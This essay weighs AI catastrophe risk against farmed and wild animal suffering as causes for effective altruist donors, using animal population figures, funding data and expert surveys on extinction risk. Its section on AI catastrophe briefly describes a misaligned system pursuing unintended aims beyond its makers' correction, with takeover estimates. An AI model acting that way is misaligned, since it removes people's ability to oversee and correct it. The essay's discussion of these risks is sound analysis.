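# AI risk or animal welfare: comparing farmed and wild animal suffering with AI catastrophe as a priority

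## What is being compared and how

Reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe and reducing animal suffering are two of the causes that compete for money and careers within effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with limited means. A donor with $1 million could fund a cage-free campaign, in which a charity presses food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Or she could fund an AI safety group, whose researchers look for ways to keep very capable AI systems from doing catastrophic harm. If the campaign works, it changes the lives of a number of hens that can be roughly estimated, within a few years. The safety group may never learn whether its work made a difference, because the catastrophe it tries to prevent would happen once or not at all.

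Much of the recent debate has taken place on the Effective Altruism Forum. In March 2026 the forum held a debate week on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, will probably go well for animals if it goes well for humans. The underlying practical question for donors is whether to prioritize AI risk or animal welfare, and the animal side is easier to quantify.

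### Animals on farms

Counts are most reliable for land animals. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), puts the number slaughtered in 2024 at 87.9 billion, or about eleven for every person alive. That was 1.85% more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Chickens far outnumber all other animals in the count, and ducks come second at 4.2 billion. Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* notes that the true total is higher, because some countries report incompletely and the FAO leaves out the male chicks that the egg industry kills.

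The FAO records fish and shrimp by weight, not number. Researchers estimate the numbers by dividing the tonnage by a typical body weight for each species, which is why the ranges are wide. Fishcount's *Numbers of farmed fish slaughtered each year* gives 130 billion farmed fish for 2022, with a range of 86 to 180 billion. Fishcount's *Numbers of farmed decapod crustaceans* gives 310 to 950 billion crustaceans for the same year, most of them shrimps and prawns (230 to 780 billion). The research organisation Rethink Priorities uses a figure of 440 billion farmed shrimp a year, well within Fishcount's range for shrimps and prawns.

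The insect figures are even less certain. Rethink Priorities' *Investments into insect farming* projects a median of 1.9 trillion fly larvae and mealworms harvested in 2025, with 90% of its simulations falling between 0.37 and 7.1 trillion. The model estimates how much production might be funded by the money investors had put into insect companies by mid-2024, and does not account for demand. More than a third of that money had gone to companies that had already closed or entered restructuring.

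Farming practices vary by species. Plant Based News, an advocacy outlet, says that chickens and pigs are kept in overcrowded barns, and that in many countries breeding sows and laying hens spend much of their lives in tiny cages. Most farmed fish suffocate in air or ice slurry without being stunned first. For crustaceans, Fishcount lists inhumane killing, live sale and long journeys as welfare problems. It also says that shrimp breeders remove the eyestalks of their breeding stock to increase egg production.

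People also kill wild animals by fishing. Compassion in World Farming (2024) reports a yearly catch of 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish between 2000 and 2019. It is a campaign group, and its research manager co-wrote the peer-reviewed study behind that figure. Rethink Priorities estimates that about 25 trillion wild shrimp are caught each year, far more than the number of animals in any farmed group.

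### How many are alive at once

The number of animals alive at any moment is a better measure of how much time animals spend in bad conditions than the number that die each year. Many broiler chickens die at about six weeks old, so a single place in a barn can account for more than eight deaths a year. Taylor (2023), in *What AI could mean for animals*, collected figures for the number of animals alive on farms at any moment.

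Evidence on the number of wild animals gets much weaker as the animals get smaller or harder to see. Callaghan, Nakagawa and Cornwell (2021), in *Global abundance estimates for 9,700 bird species*, combined expert population estimates for 724 species with records from amateur birdwatchers, and their mean was still more than eight times their median. Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, pooled measurements from around 500 sites to estimate the number of arthropods (insects, mites, spiders and their relatives) in the soil. The figures for most other groups in the table below come from Reducing Suffering's *How many wild animals are there*, where Brian Tomasik, a writer on animal suffering, gives what he calls amateur estimates. He estimated reptile numbers by multiplying densities from a few rainforest plots by the area of the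 world's tropical forest, which helps explain why the top of his range is a thousand times the bottom.

| Group | Alive at any one time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Farmed land animals | 40 billion | Taylor |
| Farmed fish | 73 to 180 billion (2015) | Fishcount |
| Farmed shrimp | 230 billion | Taylor |
| Farmed insect larvae | 142 billion, range 26 to 564 billion (model for 2025) | Rethink Priorities |
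| Wild birds | 50 billion (median), 428 billion (mean) | Callaghan and colleagues |
| Wild mammals | 100 billion to 1 trillion | Reducing Suffering |
| Wild reptiles | 100 billion to 100 trillion | Reducing Suffering |
| Wild amphibians | 100 billion to 100 trillion | Reducing Suffering |
| Wild fish | 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion or more | Reducing Suffering |
| Soil arthropods | 0.5 to 2 × 10¹⁹ | Rosenberg and colleagues |
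| Marine arthropods | at least 10¹⁸ | Reducing Suffering |
| Nematodes (roundworms) | 10²⁰ to 10²² | Reducing Suffering |

Even at the low end of the range, there are about 250 wild fish for every farmed land animal. Soil arthropods, about 95% of them mites and springtails, outnumber people by more than a billion to one. By weight, however, wild mammals make up only 5% of all mammals, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). So the claim that wild animals dwarf farmed ones holds for the number of animals, but most of those wild animals are very small, and whether they can feel anything is disputed.

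### Whether wild lives are good or bad on balance

A donor cannot judge from numbers alone whether the existence of all these animals is a tragedy. Pessimists argue from reproduction rates. A female dust mite lives at most 70 days and lays 60 to 100 eggs in her last weeks. If the population is stable, on average all but two of her offspring must die before they reproduce. The same is true of fish, frogs and most insects, which often lay far more eggs. If the young can suffer, then the typical wild animal capable of suffering lives very briefly and dies of hunger, disease or predation.

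The arithmetic is largely accepted, but its implications for suffering are disputed. An egg or a newly hatched larva may feel nothing. A death that takes seconds may weigh little against weeks of feeding and resting, and the few animals that survive account for a disproportionate share of the total time lived. In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng published a formal model, based on what evolution would favour, that supported the view that suffering prevails over enjoyment. In 2019 he and Zach Groff found an error in it, and the corrected version leaves open which of the two prevails.

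Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist at the research group Wild Animal Initiative, wrote in March 2026 that he was very uncertain but thought it somewhat more likely than not that wild experience is negative overall. He studies the subject professionally, so his uncertainty is a fair reflection of how weak the evidence is. If wild experience is negative overall, a shrinking wild population could be good and spreading wildlife to other planets would be a disaster. If it is positive, both judgments reverse. Someone who thinks the two views are equally likely, and weighs pain and pleasure of the same intensity equally, has no reason to want either more wild animals or fewer, but does have a strong reason to want the question studied before anyone makes an irreversible choice.

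### AI catastrophe

In this debate, an "AI catastrophe" means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control caused by AI. The usual fear is that a system more capable than its makers will pursue aims they did not intend, and that they will no longer be able to correct it. AI safety is the research and policy work meant to prevent such a catastrophe. An AI is "aligned" if it reliably pursues what its makers, or people in general, want.

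The leading AI systems of 2026 are language models trained on enormous amounts of human writing. They can write software and carry out computer tasks with little supervision. In March 2026, Eckerström Liedholm still treated AGI as a future development, but he noted that the prediction site Metaculus gave a 50% chance of a general AI system by 2032 and that forecasts were generally shifting to noticeably earlier dates.

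There are no statistics on AI catastrophe comparable to the slaughter figures for farmed animals, because no such catastrophe has happened. Estimates of its likelihood have to rest on arguments, forecasts and the behaviour of present systems, and people who examine the same material reach very different probabilities. A donor who trusts only what she can count will favour farmed animals for that reason alone, whether or not it is a good reason.

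### A common yardstick

Effective altruists usually compare causes by asking how large a problem is (scale), how few resources already go to it (neglectedness) and how much progress more effort would bring (tractability). Loosely used, these are headings for a discussion. They can also be defined so that they multiply into a single quantity, the good that one extra dollar does:

*good per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)*

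The first factor is scale, the second is tractability and the third is neglectedness. The percentages cancel when the factors are multiplied, which prevents double counting. A problem scores zero if more money would make no progress on it, even if it is huge, or if it doesn't matter, even if it is cheap to fix.

*Why Wild Animals?*, by Animal Charity Evaluators, applies this reasoning within the animal cause. The organisation, which recommends charities to donors, estimates that there are around 10¹⁵ wild vertebrates and 112 billion farmed animals. It also estimates that farmed animal welfare receives $200 million a year worldwide, while the handful of charities for wild animal welfare receive less than $10 million together. The funding estimates are undated, but they appear beside a slaughter count of 83.3 billion land animals, which is close to the FAO's total for 2022. They are therefore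 probably several years old, and funding may have grown since.

On those figures, the donor's $1 million would raise spending on farmed animals by 0.5% and spending on wild animals by at least 10%. If the two problems had the same scale and tractability, her money would do at least twenty times as much good for wild animals. Scale also seems to favor wild animals. Animal Charity Evaluators still prioritizes farmed animals alongside wild ones, because ecosystems are so complex that few tested ways of helping wild animals exist. For now, it regards research as a promising way to help them. Its judgment rests mostly on tractability, the hardest of the three factors to measure.

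AI safety is harder to place on this scale. Much of the work happens inside the companies that build AI, where it is often unclear whether a project makes a product safer or simply better. A total that includes company staff and government institutes will be much higher than one that covers only charitable grants, so anyone who calls AI safety more or less neglected than animal welfare should say which total they are using. The two causes also draw on some of the same donors and staff. In October 2023, Taylor wrote that AI could be bad for animals partly because its risks might draw attention and money away from them.

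Expected value accounts for the uncertainty by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose, with invented figures, that giving $1 million to the safety group has a one in 100 million chance of averting the death of all 8 billion people. The gift then saves 80 lives in expectation, although it almost certainly saves none. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected number falls to 8, and it is hard to see what evidence could distinguish the two probabilities. Counting the generations who would otherwise never be born raises the result enormously. Comparing 80 human lives with, say, a million hens freed from cages also requires a judgment about how much a hen's welfare counts relative to a person's.

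The donor also needs to know the value of the next dollar, which can be quite different from the average. A campaign group with a strong record may have won its pledges from the companies that were easiest to persuade, so each new pledge costs more than the last. A research group may have all the money it can use but too few people to hire. Donors mostly see past averages because charities can document them, but this donor's $1 million pays for whatever would not have happened without it.

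### The four positions

Those who put animals first argue that money should go to work such as the cage-free campaign, because animals are already suffering on a vast scale and some ways of reducing that suffering are well tested. Those who put AI risk first argue that a catastrophe would deprive humanity of its whole future and may be close enough that preventing it cannot wait. Advocates of work on AI for animals, or "AI x animals", expect advanced AI to affect animals' welfare for a very long time and want to fund work that makes those effects better. The fourth position is that nobody can tell whether AI safety leaves animals better or worse off, so concern for animals gives no clear reason to fund or oppose it.

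## The case for putting present animal suffering first

People who put animals first usually rest their case on four premises:

1. Animals are suffering severely now, so nobody needs a forecast to establish that the problem is real.
2. The number of animals is enormous.
3. Very little money and very few people go to helping them.
4. Some ways of helping them have a measured record.

From these four premises, advocates conclude that the next dollar should go to animals. Strictly, this conclusion also requires a fifth premise, that a dollar spent on animals does more good than a dollar spent on anything else, including AI safety. Advocates tend to focus on the first three premises, while critics mostly challenge the last two.

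By May 2026, people in philanthropy were expecting hundreds of billions of dollars from new AI fortunes. Grover (2026), in *With the influx of new funding, don't hunt for new problems*, urges effective altruists not to look for new causes to spend the money on while billions of chickens are still in cages. Grover objects that the movement recognised animal suffering long before most people did, but then treated all of it, from farmed pigs to wild insects, as a single cause that competes for money as if it were one project. Grover puts stopping this suffering first only "beyond making sure we don't all die", and says many animal advocates in the movement agree that the most critical work today is making sure AI goes well.

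Lewis Bollard, who leads farm animal welfare work at Coefficient Giving, makes a similar point with more numbers. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is a large funder whose money comes mostly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In *The AI Windfall* (August 2026), Bollard says that factory farming, like human disease, is a broad label for many separate problems. By his figures, about 10 billion animals are in cages and crates at any one time, and farms raise about 70 billion chickens a year from breeds that grow too fast for their legs and hearts. He also describes practices that are almost unknown, such as raising 170 to 700 billion fish a year just to feed them to mandarin fish. Even the bottom of that range is above Fishcount's central estimate for all farmed fish, so if Bollard is right, the official tonnage behind that estimate must miss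 most of these feeder fish. He says the ranges are so wide because nobody has bothered to count the animals accurately.

Grover also claims that animal suffering far exceeds human suffering under any reasonable way of weighing the two. That is too strong, because some weightings by number of neurons put the total welfare of farmed animals far below humanity's. Erich Grunewald, who agrees that animal welfare is underfunded, replied that the large number of animals suffering isn't enough to make them the priority. He wrote that if funders should pay for whatever is most cost-effective, advocates have to argue for animal welfare on its cost-effectiveness.

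### Neglect and the record of campaigns

The third premise is easy to support. *Preparing the Animal Movement for AGI* (Kankyoku, 2026) puts the animal advocacy movement's worldwide budget at about $300 million a year. Americans alone gave about two thousand times that amount to charity in 2025, based on figures in *A tech podcast inspired AI workers to donate $40 million* (Fore, 2026).

A field with a small budget probably still has good unfunded opportunities, since the first donors can choose the best ones. But neglect alone does not show that money would do more good there than elsewhere, because progress may not be achievable. mjkerrison, a reader of Grover's post, objected that it relied on the importance of the problem, mentioned its neglect only briefly and did not directly address tractability. The reader also asked how many projects were ready to receive money, and warned that hiring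 in a hurry can do net harm.

The fourth premise is meant to answer this, because campaigners can point to specific wins. Bollard mentions Brazil's nationwide ban on producing and selling foie gras, and the first animal welfare policy from Aeon, Japan's largest retailer. He also praises the Open Wing Alliance, which unites more than 80 groups in over 70 countries against the worst abuses of chickens. Bollard's job is to fund such work, so he is not a neutral judge of it. A company's policy also doesn't help hens until the company carries it out, though people can visit the farms to check whether it has.

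Safety researchers can't easily produce such a record, so the donor with $1 million has better evidence about the cage-free campaign. That doesn't guarantee her a better return, because a large benefit that is poorly measured can still be worth more than a small, well-measured one. How the two compare depends on the cost estimates for each.

### Three objections to waiting

Some people give animals a low priority because they expect advanced AI to end factory farming anyway. In a reply to Grover, Aidan Kankyoku wrote that he was worried by how many people outside animal advocacy treat this as certain. He reported that after leaders from animal advocacy and AI safety met in San Francisco in February 2026, many of the AI safety people were at least partly convinced that they could not take it for granted. Kankyoku is an advocate describing how well his own side argued, and he gives no numbers.

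Advocates object that the claim "AI will fix it" comes with no mechanism. AI would have to help someone make a meat substitute that is cheap and appealing enough, regulators would have to allow it, and shoppers would have to switch. Meat producers can also use AI. Plant Based News' *AI Caught In ‘Tug-Of-War’ Between Animal Agriculture And Advocacy* reports that farmers already use it to monitor animals' health and control temperature, and that some people fear it will make farming even more intensive. Xia and Taylor (2025), in *How could AI affect different animal advocacy interventions?*, think AI could either make exploitation more efficient or drastically reduce suffering.

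Someone who puts AI risk first can accept all of this. Her case requires only that preventing a catastrophe matter more or be more urgent, whether or not AI would rescue animals. The objection works against people who use AI as a reason not to worry about farms, but not against the main argument for AI safety.

Another complaint is that speculative stakes can always be made to exceed real ones, because a donor can imagine a bigger future however weak the evidence that the gift affects it. Take the invented $1 million gift that saves 80 lives in expectation. If the donor also counts future people, and there are a thousand times as many of them, the chance of success can be a thousand times smaller and the gift still saves 80 lives in expectation. A donor can't raise the total for a cage-free campaign in this way, because the campaign affects a limited number of hens.

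Animal advocates can't reject this kind of reasoning altogether, though, because some of them multiply a modest probability that insects feel anything by trillions of insects. They can more reasonably ask what evidence supports a given probability. Many people who work on AI safety also think a catastrophe is fairly likely and would kill people alive today, in which case they don't need to count future generations.

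Ariel Simnegar, who also replied to Grover, argues more narrowly that because many effective altruists are so averse to risk, an extra donation to animal welfare makes more sense for them than one to AI safety. This depends on which risk they want to avoid. A donor who most wants to avoid achieving nothing should prefer animal welfare, but one who most fears the worst outcomes may prefer AI safety. Simnegar also thinks that donors who want to maximise total welfare might do better still by funding work on the future of animals and digital minds.

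The third objection is that animals suffering now can't wait. Broiler chickens live so briefly that a reform next year will help hardly any of those in barns today. Animals also can't vote or protest, so it is easy for people to keep putting off helping them. But a child who dies of malaria this year can't benefit from next year's bed nets, so urgency is a reason to help anyone who is suffering now, not animals in particular. And if an AI catastrophe may be close, safety work can't wait either. There will probably still be chickens to help in ten years, but by then it may be too late to prevent a catastrophe.

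### What effective altruists say and what they fund

In January 2026 a fundraiser for farmed animal charities presented figures suggesting that effective altruists underfund animal advocacy by their own standards. In surveys, the movement's leaders and its wider community suggested that 18% to 24% of resources should go to animals, but only about 7% of the money did.

The figures come from different years and different groups. The leaders' answers come from a 2024 survey connected with the Meta Coordination Forum, a gathering of people who run effective altruist organisations. The leaders gave the rough percentage of resources they thought the community should devote to each area over the next five years. The community's answers come from a 2023 survey. For actual spending, the fundraiser used a 2025 update of historical funding data but replaced the numbers for Coefficient Giving and Longview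 Philanthropy, which advises large donors, with newer ones. The fundraiser acknowledged that deciding which money counts as "effective altruist" is a matter of judgment.

The gap in staffing looks smaller than the gap in funding. In a 2024 survey, 115 people who worked in the movement said they worked on animal welfare, compared with 266 on AI risk. Adding biosecurity and other existential risks to AI brings the second figure to 425, nearly four times the first. However, people could choose several causes, so some are counted more than once. Animal welfare received 11.7% of all the choices, which is below the share survey respondents favoured but well above its share of the money.

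Coefficient Giving accounts for about two thirds of the grant money in the data, but its dominance doesn't explain the gap. It gave 9% of its funding to farm animals in 2025, which falls short of the surveys but is above the average for all donors. If the overall figure is 7%, the other donors together gave only about 3%.

The fundraiser also suspected that people had missed the caveats in a cautious message. Leaders may have meant that AI safety looked somewhat more pressing, with wide margins of error, and that factory farming was also very important, but people heard that AI safety is the most pressing problem. The best reply is that AI risk also receives a smaller share of funding than survey respondents preferred. Only global health receives a larger share than they preferred, at over twice the amount, so the figures don't show that money respondents wanted for animals went to AI instead.

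Global health has the advantage of GiveWell, which recommends charities in that field and had a long head start in reaching ordinary donors. Each year, GiveWell directs three to four times as much money from donors other than Coefficient Giving as the entire animal budget in the data. Few of those donors are likely to have answered the surveys. This weakens the charge of hypocrisy, because the movement never controlled much of the money that makes the animal share look small.

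People who replied to the comparison offered several other explanations:

- Animal welfare may be many people's second choice. They would give it a decent share of an imaginary budget, but they give their own money and careers to their first choice.
- Most people eat animals, which makes this cause more uncomfortable to think about than malaria.
- Senior jobs are scarce in animal advocacy, so experienced staff may drift to causes with more money.
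- Some supporters give directly to groups such as PETA, and those gifts may not appear in the data.

Nobody has tested how much each of these matters. Some readers also questioned whether the surveys were the right standard. Survey respondents don't commit any money, whereas a donor has to think about what other funders are doing and what her money would add. If the aim is to do the most good, funding should follow good judgment about causes, and a poll may be a poor guide to that. The fundraiser accepted that the surveys were a flawed proxy. The comparison is decent evidence that many effective altruists would like animals to receive more funding, but weak evidence about whether the next dollar would do more good if spent on animals than on AI safety.

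### Whether effective altruism is becoming an AI safety movement

Some advocates think money is only part of the problem. One person who has raised funds for animal welfare for twelve years recalled that effective altruism conferences devoted whole floors to animals about five years ago. The fundraiser said that attendees are now lucky to find one panel on the subject because AI dominates the conferences. This is one person's memory, not a count of sessions. A survey researcher replied that community members had been giving animal welfare a higher priority in recent years. They could both be right if concern about AI has grown even faster, or if conference organisers have shifted towards AI more than attendees have.

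An essay that the forum's staff reposted from Substack goes further and warns that the movement is in danger of losing its soul. The essayist says that many people who used to call themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, has decided to concentrate on AI, and the essayist takes this as a declaration that the work of comparing causes is finished. The essayist fears that people will start pursuing influence and respectable AI policy as a way of doing good, and after a few years forget what the influence was for. In the opening anecdote, only three or four of about 25 people at a retreat are vegan or vegetarian, where the essayist would once have expected around 70%. But the essayist labels the anecdote as fictionalised, so it isn't evidence of a trend.

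The essayist's proposed remedy is for people who say their AI project helps the world most to look regularly at factory farming and explain why the project matters more. That seems a fair test, and some AI projects would probably fail it. A project that actually lowered the risk of extinction might pass. The essayist does not claim that animals should come before AI safety, and concedes that many people are right to drop the effective altruist label because it makes alliances harder.

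### Money from people who work in AI

AI companies have also become a source of money for animal charities. Fore reports Bollard's estimate that donors with ties to the AI industry had given roughly $40 million to help farmed animals by late July 2026. That is about 13% of the movement's yearly budget, based on Kankyoku's figure for the budget. Fore traces much of the momentum to August 2025, when Bollard appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's technology podcast. Patel then offered to match $250,000 of donations through FarmKind, a donation platform, and donors used up the offer in less than two days. His campaign eventually raised $2.3 million, and repeat donors have added $200,000. Most of the $40 million therefore came from outside the campaign, although the dinners that Patel and Bollard organised at AI companies may have prompted some of those donations.

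Much larger sums may follow. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of its staff take part in a programme for donating shares. The company matches longer-serving employees' pledges three to one and newer employees' pledges one to one. The news site TechCrunch estimated the staff pledges at $23 billion and the company's match at roughly $53 billion, at a share price of $95. If 1% of the combined $76 billion went to animals, that would be $760 million, or two and a half times the movement's yearly budget. Nobody knows what the percentage will be, and by 23 November the share price had fallen below $88.

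Anthropic's seven founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company's filing describes these promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report, many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, told the reporter he expected "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy but had so far connected with only a couple of Anthropic employees.

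AI safety groups may well gain more from Anthropic employees' donations than animal charities do. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, from March 2026, identifies several advisory groups that could steer donations towards AI safety. It also quotes Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky as saying that many of his colleagues are socially part of the AI safety community. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which funds both causes. Animal charities could therefore receive far more money than they do now but a smaller share of the total.

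They would also have to find good uses for it. One estimate from within the movement is that its four largest funds could absorb about $120 million of new money in a year, with a little over half going to expand work that already succeeds. In May 2026 Itsi Weinstock argued in reply to Grover that donors should favour animal welfare as long as money is its main constraint. By August Bollard predicted that the main constraint might soon be "everything else", including talent and strategy. If he is right, Weinstock's argument may soon stop holding.

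Timing matters for the donor with $1 million. According to Transformer, Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity group SecureBio, reasons that if your favourite charities will receive a lot of money next year, your own dollars are worth more now. Bollard tells donors outside the AI industry that animal groups still need them, particularly for long commitments, and that their gifts will matter most if AI shares crash and the new money stops coming. Kaufman's reasoning applies at least as well to AI safety, so it gives her a reason to donate soon but not a reason to choose one cause over the other.

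## The case for putting AI risk first

People who put AI risk first rely on two arguments. The first is that AI risk *outweighs* animal suffering because an AI catastrophe would be so bad, and is likely enough, that lowering its probability does more good than helping animals, even if cage-free campaigns are as good as their supporters think. The second is that advanced AI *undercuts* today's animal work by making it pointless, either because AI will end factory farming or because upheaval will erase whatever campaigners have won.

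The outweighing and undercutting arguments need different evidence, though people often confuse them. Showing that AI risk outweighs animal suffering requires comparing a hen's welfare with a person's. The undercutting argument doesn't require that comparison, so it could persuade a donor who values hens as highly as people, but it does require a forecast of how AI will affect farming.

### How likely a catastrophe is

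Many of the published estimates come from a survey of AI researchers. The same person has led it four times since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results of the fourth round. The researchers answered in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. They put the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity at a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. In the 2023 round the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

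Only 10% of the people invited replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. But the sample probably underrepresents staff from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences the organisers drew names from.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines the outcome more narrowly. The institute asked its standing panel of AI experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The experts answered for a "slow" world, where AI is only a capable assistant, and a "rapid" one, where by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

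| Who answered | When | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, no deadline | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Panel of AI experts | May to June 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% (slow), 10% (rapid) |
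| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Extinction within ten years | More than 10% |

The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) includes an estimate from Hubinger, whose job is to align AI systems with human values. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner who helped found deep learning, thought a 10% risk within a decade was not unreasonable. But he added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

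The rows of the table can't be averaged, because the outcomes, deadlines and people differ. The 59 leaders were attending a summit on existential risk, so most had already decided that the risk deserved their careers. The effect of selection can be very large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean estimate of 50.5% among people who came to a public event on the subject at Harvard, before it started. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from under 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It also lists 10% to 25% for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him as referring to something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which could leave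 most people alive.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News's *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, and she thinks claims about AI catastrophe are not. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that an AI could easily produce a virus that kills everyone, since one step out of order ruins the result. His objection addresses one route to extinction and is weaker against a permanent loss of control, which doesn't require a virus.

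Someone who treats the risk as negligible disagrees with the 51% of surveyed researchers who put it at 10% or higher, though their estimates don't establish that the probability is 10%.

### Counting only people alive today

About 8.3 billion people are alive, so a 10% chance that AI kills everyone means 830 million expected deaths. The survey figures can't be used directly in this calculation, because most of them include disempowerment, which many people might survive. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of the people alive, in which case a 10% chance of takeover means 415 million expected deaths. The expert panel considered only catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity, so its estimates imply at least 17 million expected deaths if progress is slow and 83 million if it is rapid.

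If each victim would lose 40 years of life, the expected loss is 33 billion years of human life for a 10% chance of extinction and about 0.7 billion for the panel's lowest figure. Farms hold about 40 billion land animals at any moment, so each year of farming involves 40 billion years of animal life. If, purely for illustration, a year on a farm is as bad as losing a hundredth of a year of human life, the 10% chance of extinction is as bad as 83 years of farming at today's scale, and the panel's lowest figure is equivalent to less than two years. If a year on a farm is as bad as losing a tenth of a human year, the 10% chance is equivalent to about eight years of farming and the panel's lowest figure to about two months.

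A person who cares only about those alive today can therefore put either problem first, depending on how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and how much they think animals count. These calculations leave out fish and shrimp. They also compare only the sizes of the two problems, so a donor would need cost figures to find the break-even point.

Even so, if Hubinger is right about the next ten years, a donor who gives to AI safety is helping to protect herself and everyone she knows.

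### Adding future generations

Extinction would also prevent future people from being born. If the population stayed at 8 billion and people lived for 80 years, 100 million people would be born each year, which adds up to 100 billion over a thousand years and 100 trillion over a million years. The hypothetical $1 million gift described earlier has a one in 100 million chance of averting extinction, so it saves 80 living people in expectation. It also preserves an expected 1,000 future lives if humanity would otherwise last another thousand years, or 1 million if humanity would last another million years. In the million-year case, future people account for more than 99.9% of the gift's value.

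The million-year figure holds only if humanity becomes very safe after surviving AI. If the chance of extinction from all causes stayed at one in ten per century, humanity would last about a thousand years on average. To expect a million years, a donor has to believe the risk will fall to around one in 10,000 per century. Advocates can argue that a civilisation with aligned AI would be much better at protecting itself, but this is a further forecast, and most of the total depends on it.

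People also disagree about whether it is a moral loss if extinction prevents future people from being born. A common argument for counting them is that a person's date of birth shouldn't affect how much her welfare matters. That seems right for people who will exist whatever we do. For example, burying toxic waste that poisons someone in 2200 is no better than poisoning someone now. Extinction is different because the future people would never exist, so they wouldn't be deprived of anything. Those who count them anyway usually hold that a world with more good lives is better, whether or not anyone is harmed when those lives never happen. Others think we should improve the lives of people who exist or will exist anyway, but have no comparable reason to create more happy people.

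Someone who counts future people should also consider future animals. There are about five farmed land animals for every person today, and if that ratio held, each new human generation would have its own factory farms. Including these animals complicates the case for preventing extinction.

### Three versions of the undercutting argument

The claim that AI undercuts animal work does not depend on this arithmetic. A forum contributor who writes as RobertM argued that if advanced AI arrives and people survive, there will be no farming industry in any meaningful sense, because cultured meat would be cheap and much better than meat from animals. A few people might still keep animals for meat, but hardly anyone would want them to suffer, and preventing the suffering would cost almost nothing.

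In July 2025 Hayley Clatterbuck and a co-author at Rethink Priorities examined this kind of reasoning. They had often heard it at an effective altruism conference, including from people who had begun to doubt their own projects outside AI. They distinguished three versions:

1. Aligned AI will solve the problem, so people shouldn't spend money now on what AI will soon do better.
2. Misaligned AI will kill everyone or worse, so nothing achieved in other causes will matter.
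3. AI will change the world so much that current plans will stop working, so people should build up resources and wait.

The first two arguments combine into a dilemma. If AI goes well, it ends factory farming without the donor's help, and if it goes badly, nobody is left to run the farms. Either way, the donor's cage-free campaign seems to make no difference. This reasoning works only if the AI transition is close to a single event that ends very well or very badly. Clatterbuck and her co-author think it may be a series of changes spread over years and places, with plenty of time for farms to keep operating and for campaigns to improve them.

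They propose judging whether AI will solve a given problem by looking at what a solution requires. Some problems need only a discovery, while others also need cultural, legal or economic change. They are most confident that AI will help with discovery and much less sure that it will move culture or politics the right way. They also ask how soon the project's benefits will arrive and whether opponents will use AI. Malaria does well on the second question because no industry profits from making the parasite harder to kill.

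Factory farming scores badly as a problem for AI to solve, for much the same reasons animal advocates give for doubting that AI would end it. Even if AI made cultured meat cheap, regulators and shoppers would have to accept it, and companies would probably need years to build the factories. The paper concludes that technology alone probably won't end factory farming, and that the same is likely true of other problems that need cultural and legal change. An aligned AI may not even try to end factory farming, since most of the people directing it would eat meat.

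Clatterbuck gave up one part of this argument in the comments. A reader replied that building the plants might take only a couple of years, because AI would speed up design and construction and newly rich investors could pay for many plants at once. Clatterbuck agreed that capacity was not a significant bottleneck, and now rested her argument mainly on social and legal barriers. She was curious what would happen if cultured meat became far cheaper before people accepted it, and thought the price difference might change the culture quite quickly. This is a substantial concession, because RobertM's side expects a very large fall in price. Her case now depends on how stubbornly people and legislatures would resist cheap substitutes, and neither side has much evidence about how they would respond to prices that low.

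The argument that AI risk should come first because misaligned AI would destroy everything depends on whether that risk differs in kind from other catastrophes. A nuclear war would also erase much of what charities achieve, yet few people think that every other charity should close until the danger has passed. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over a century at one in ten for AI and one in a thousand for nuclear weapons, though he has since revised his numbers slightly. That is a good reason to spend more on AI risk than on nuclear risk. But if the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, animal work keeps its value in the other 90% of cases. Even in the 10%, a hen freed from her cage three years before the catastrophe would have had up to three better years.

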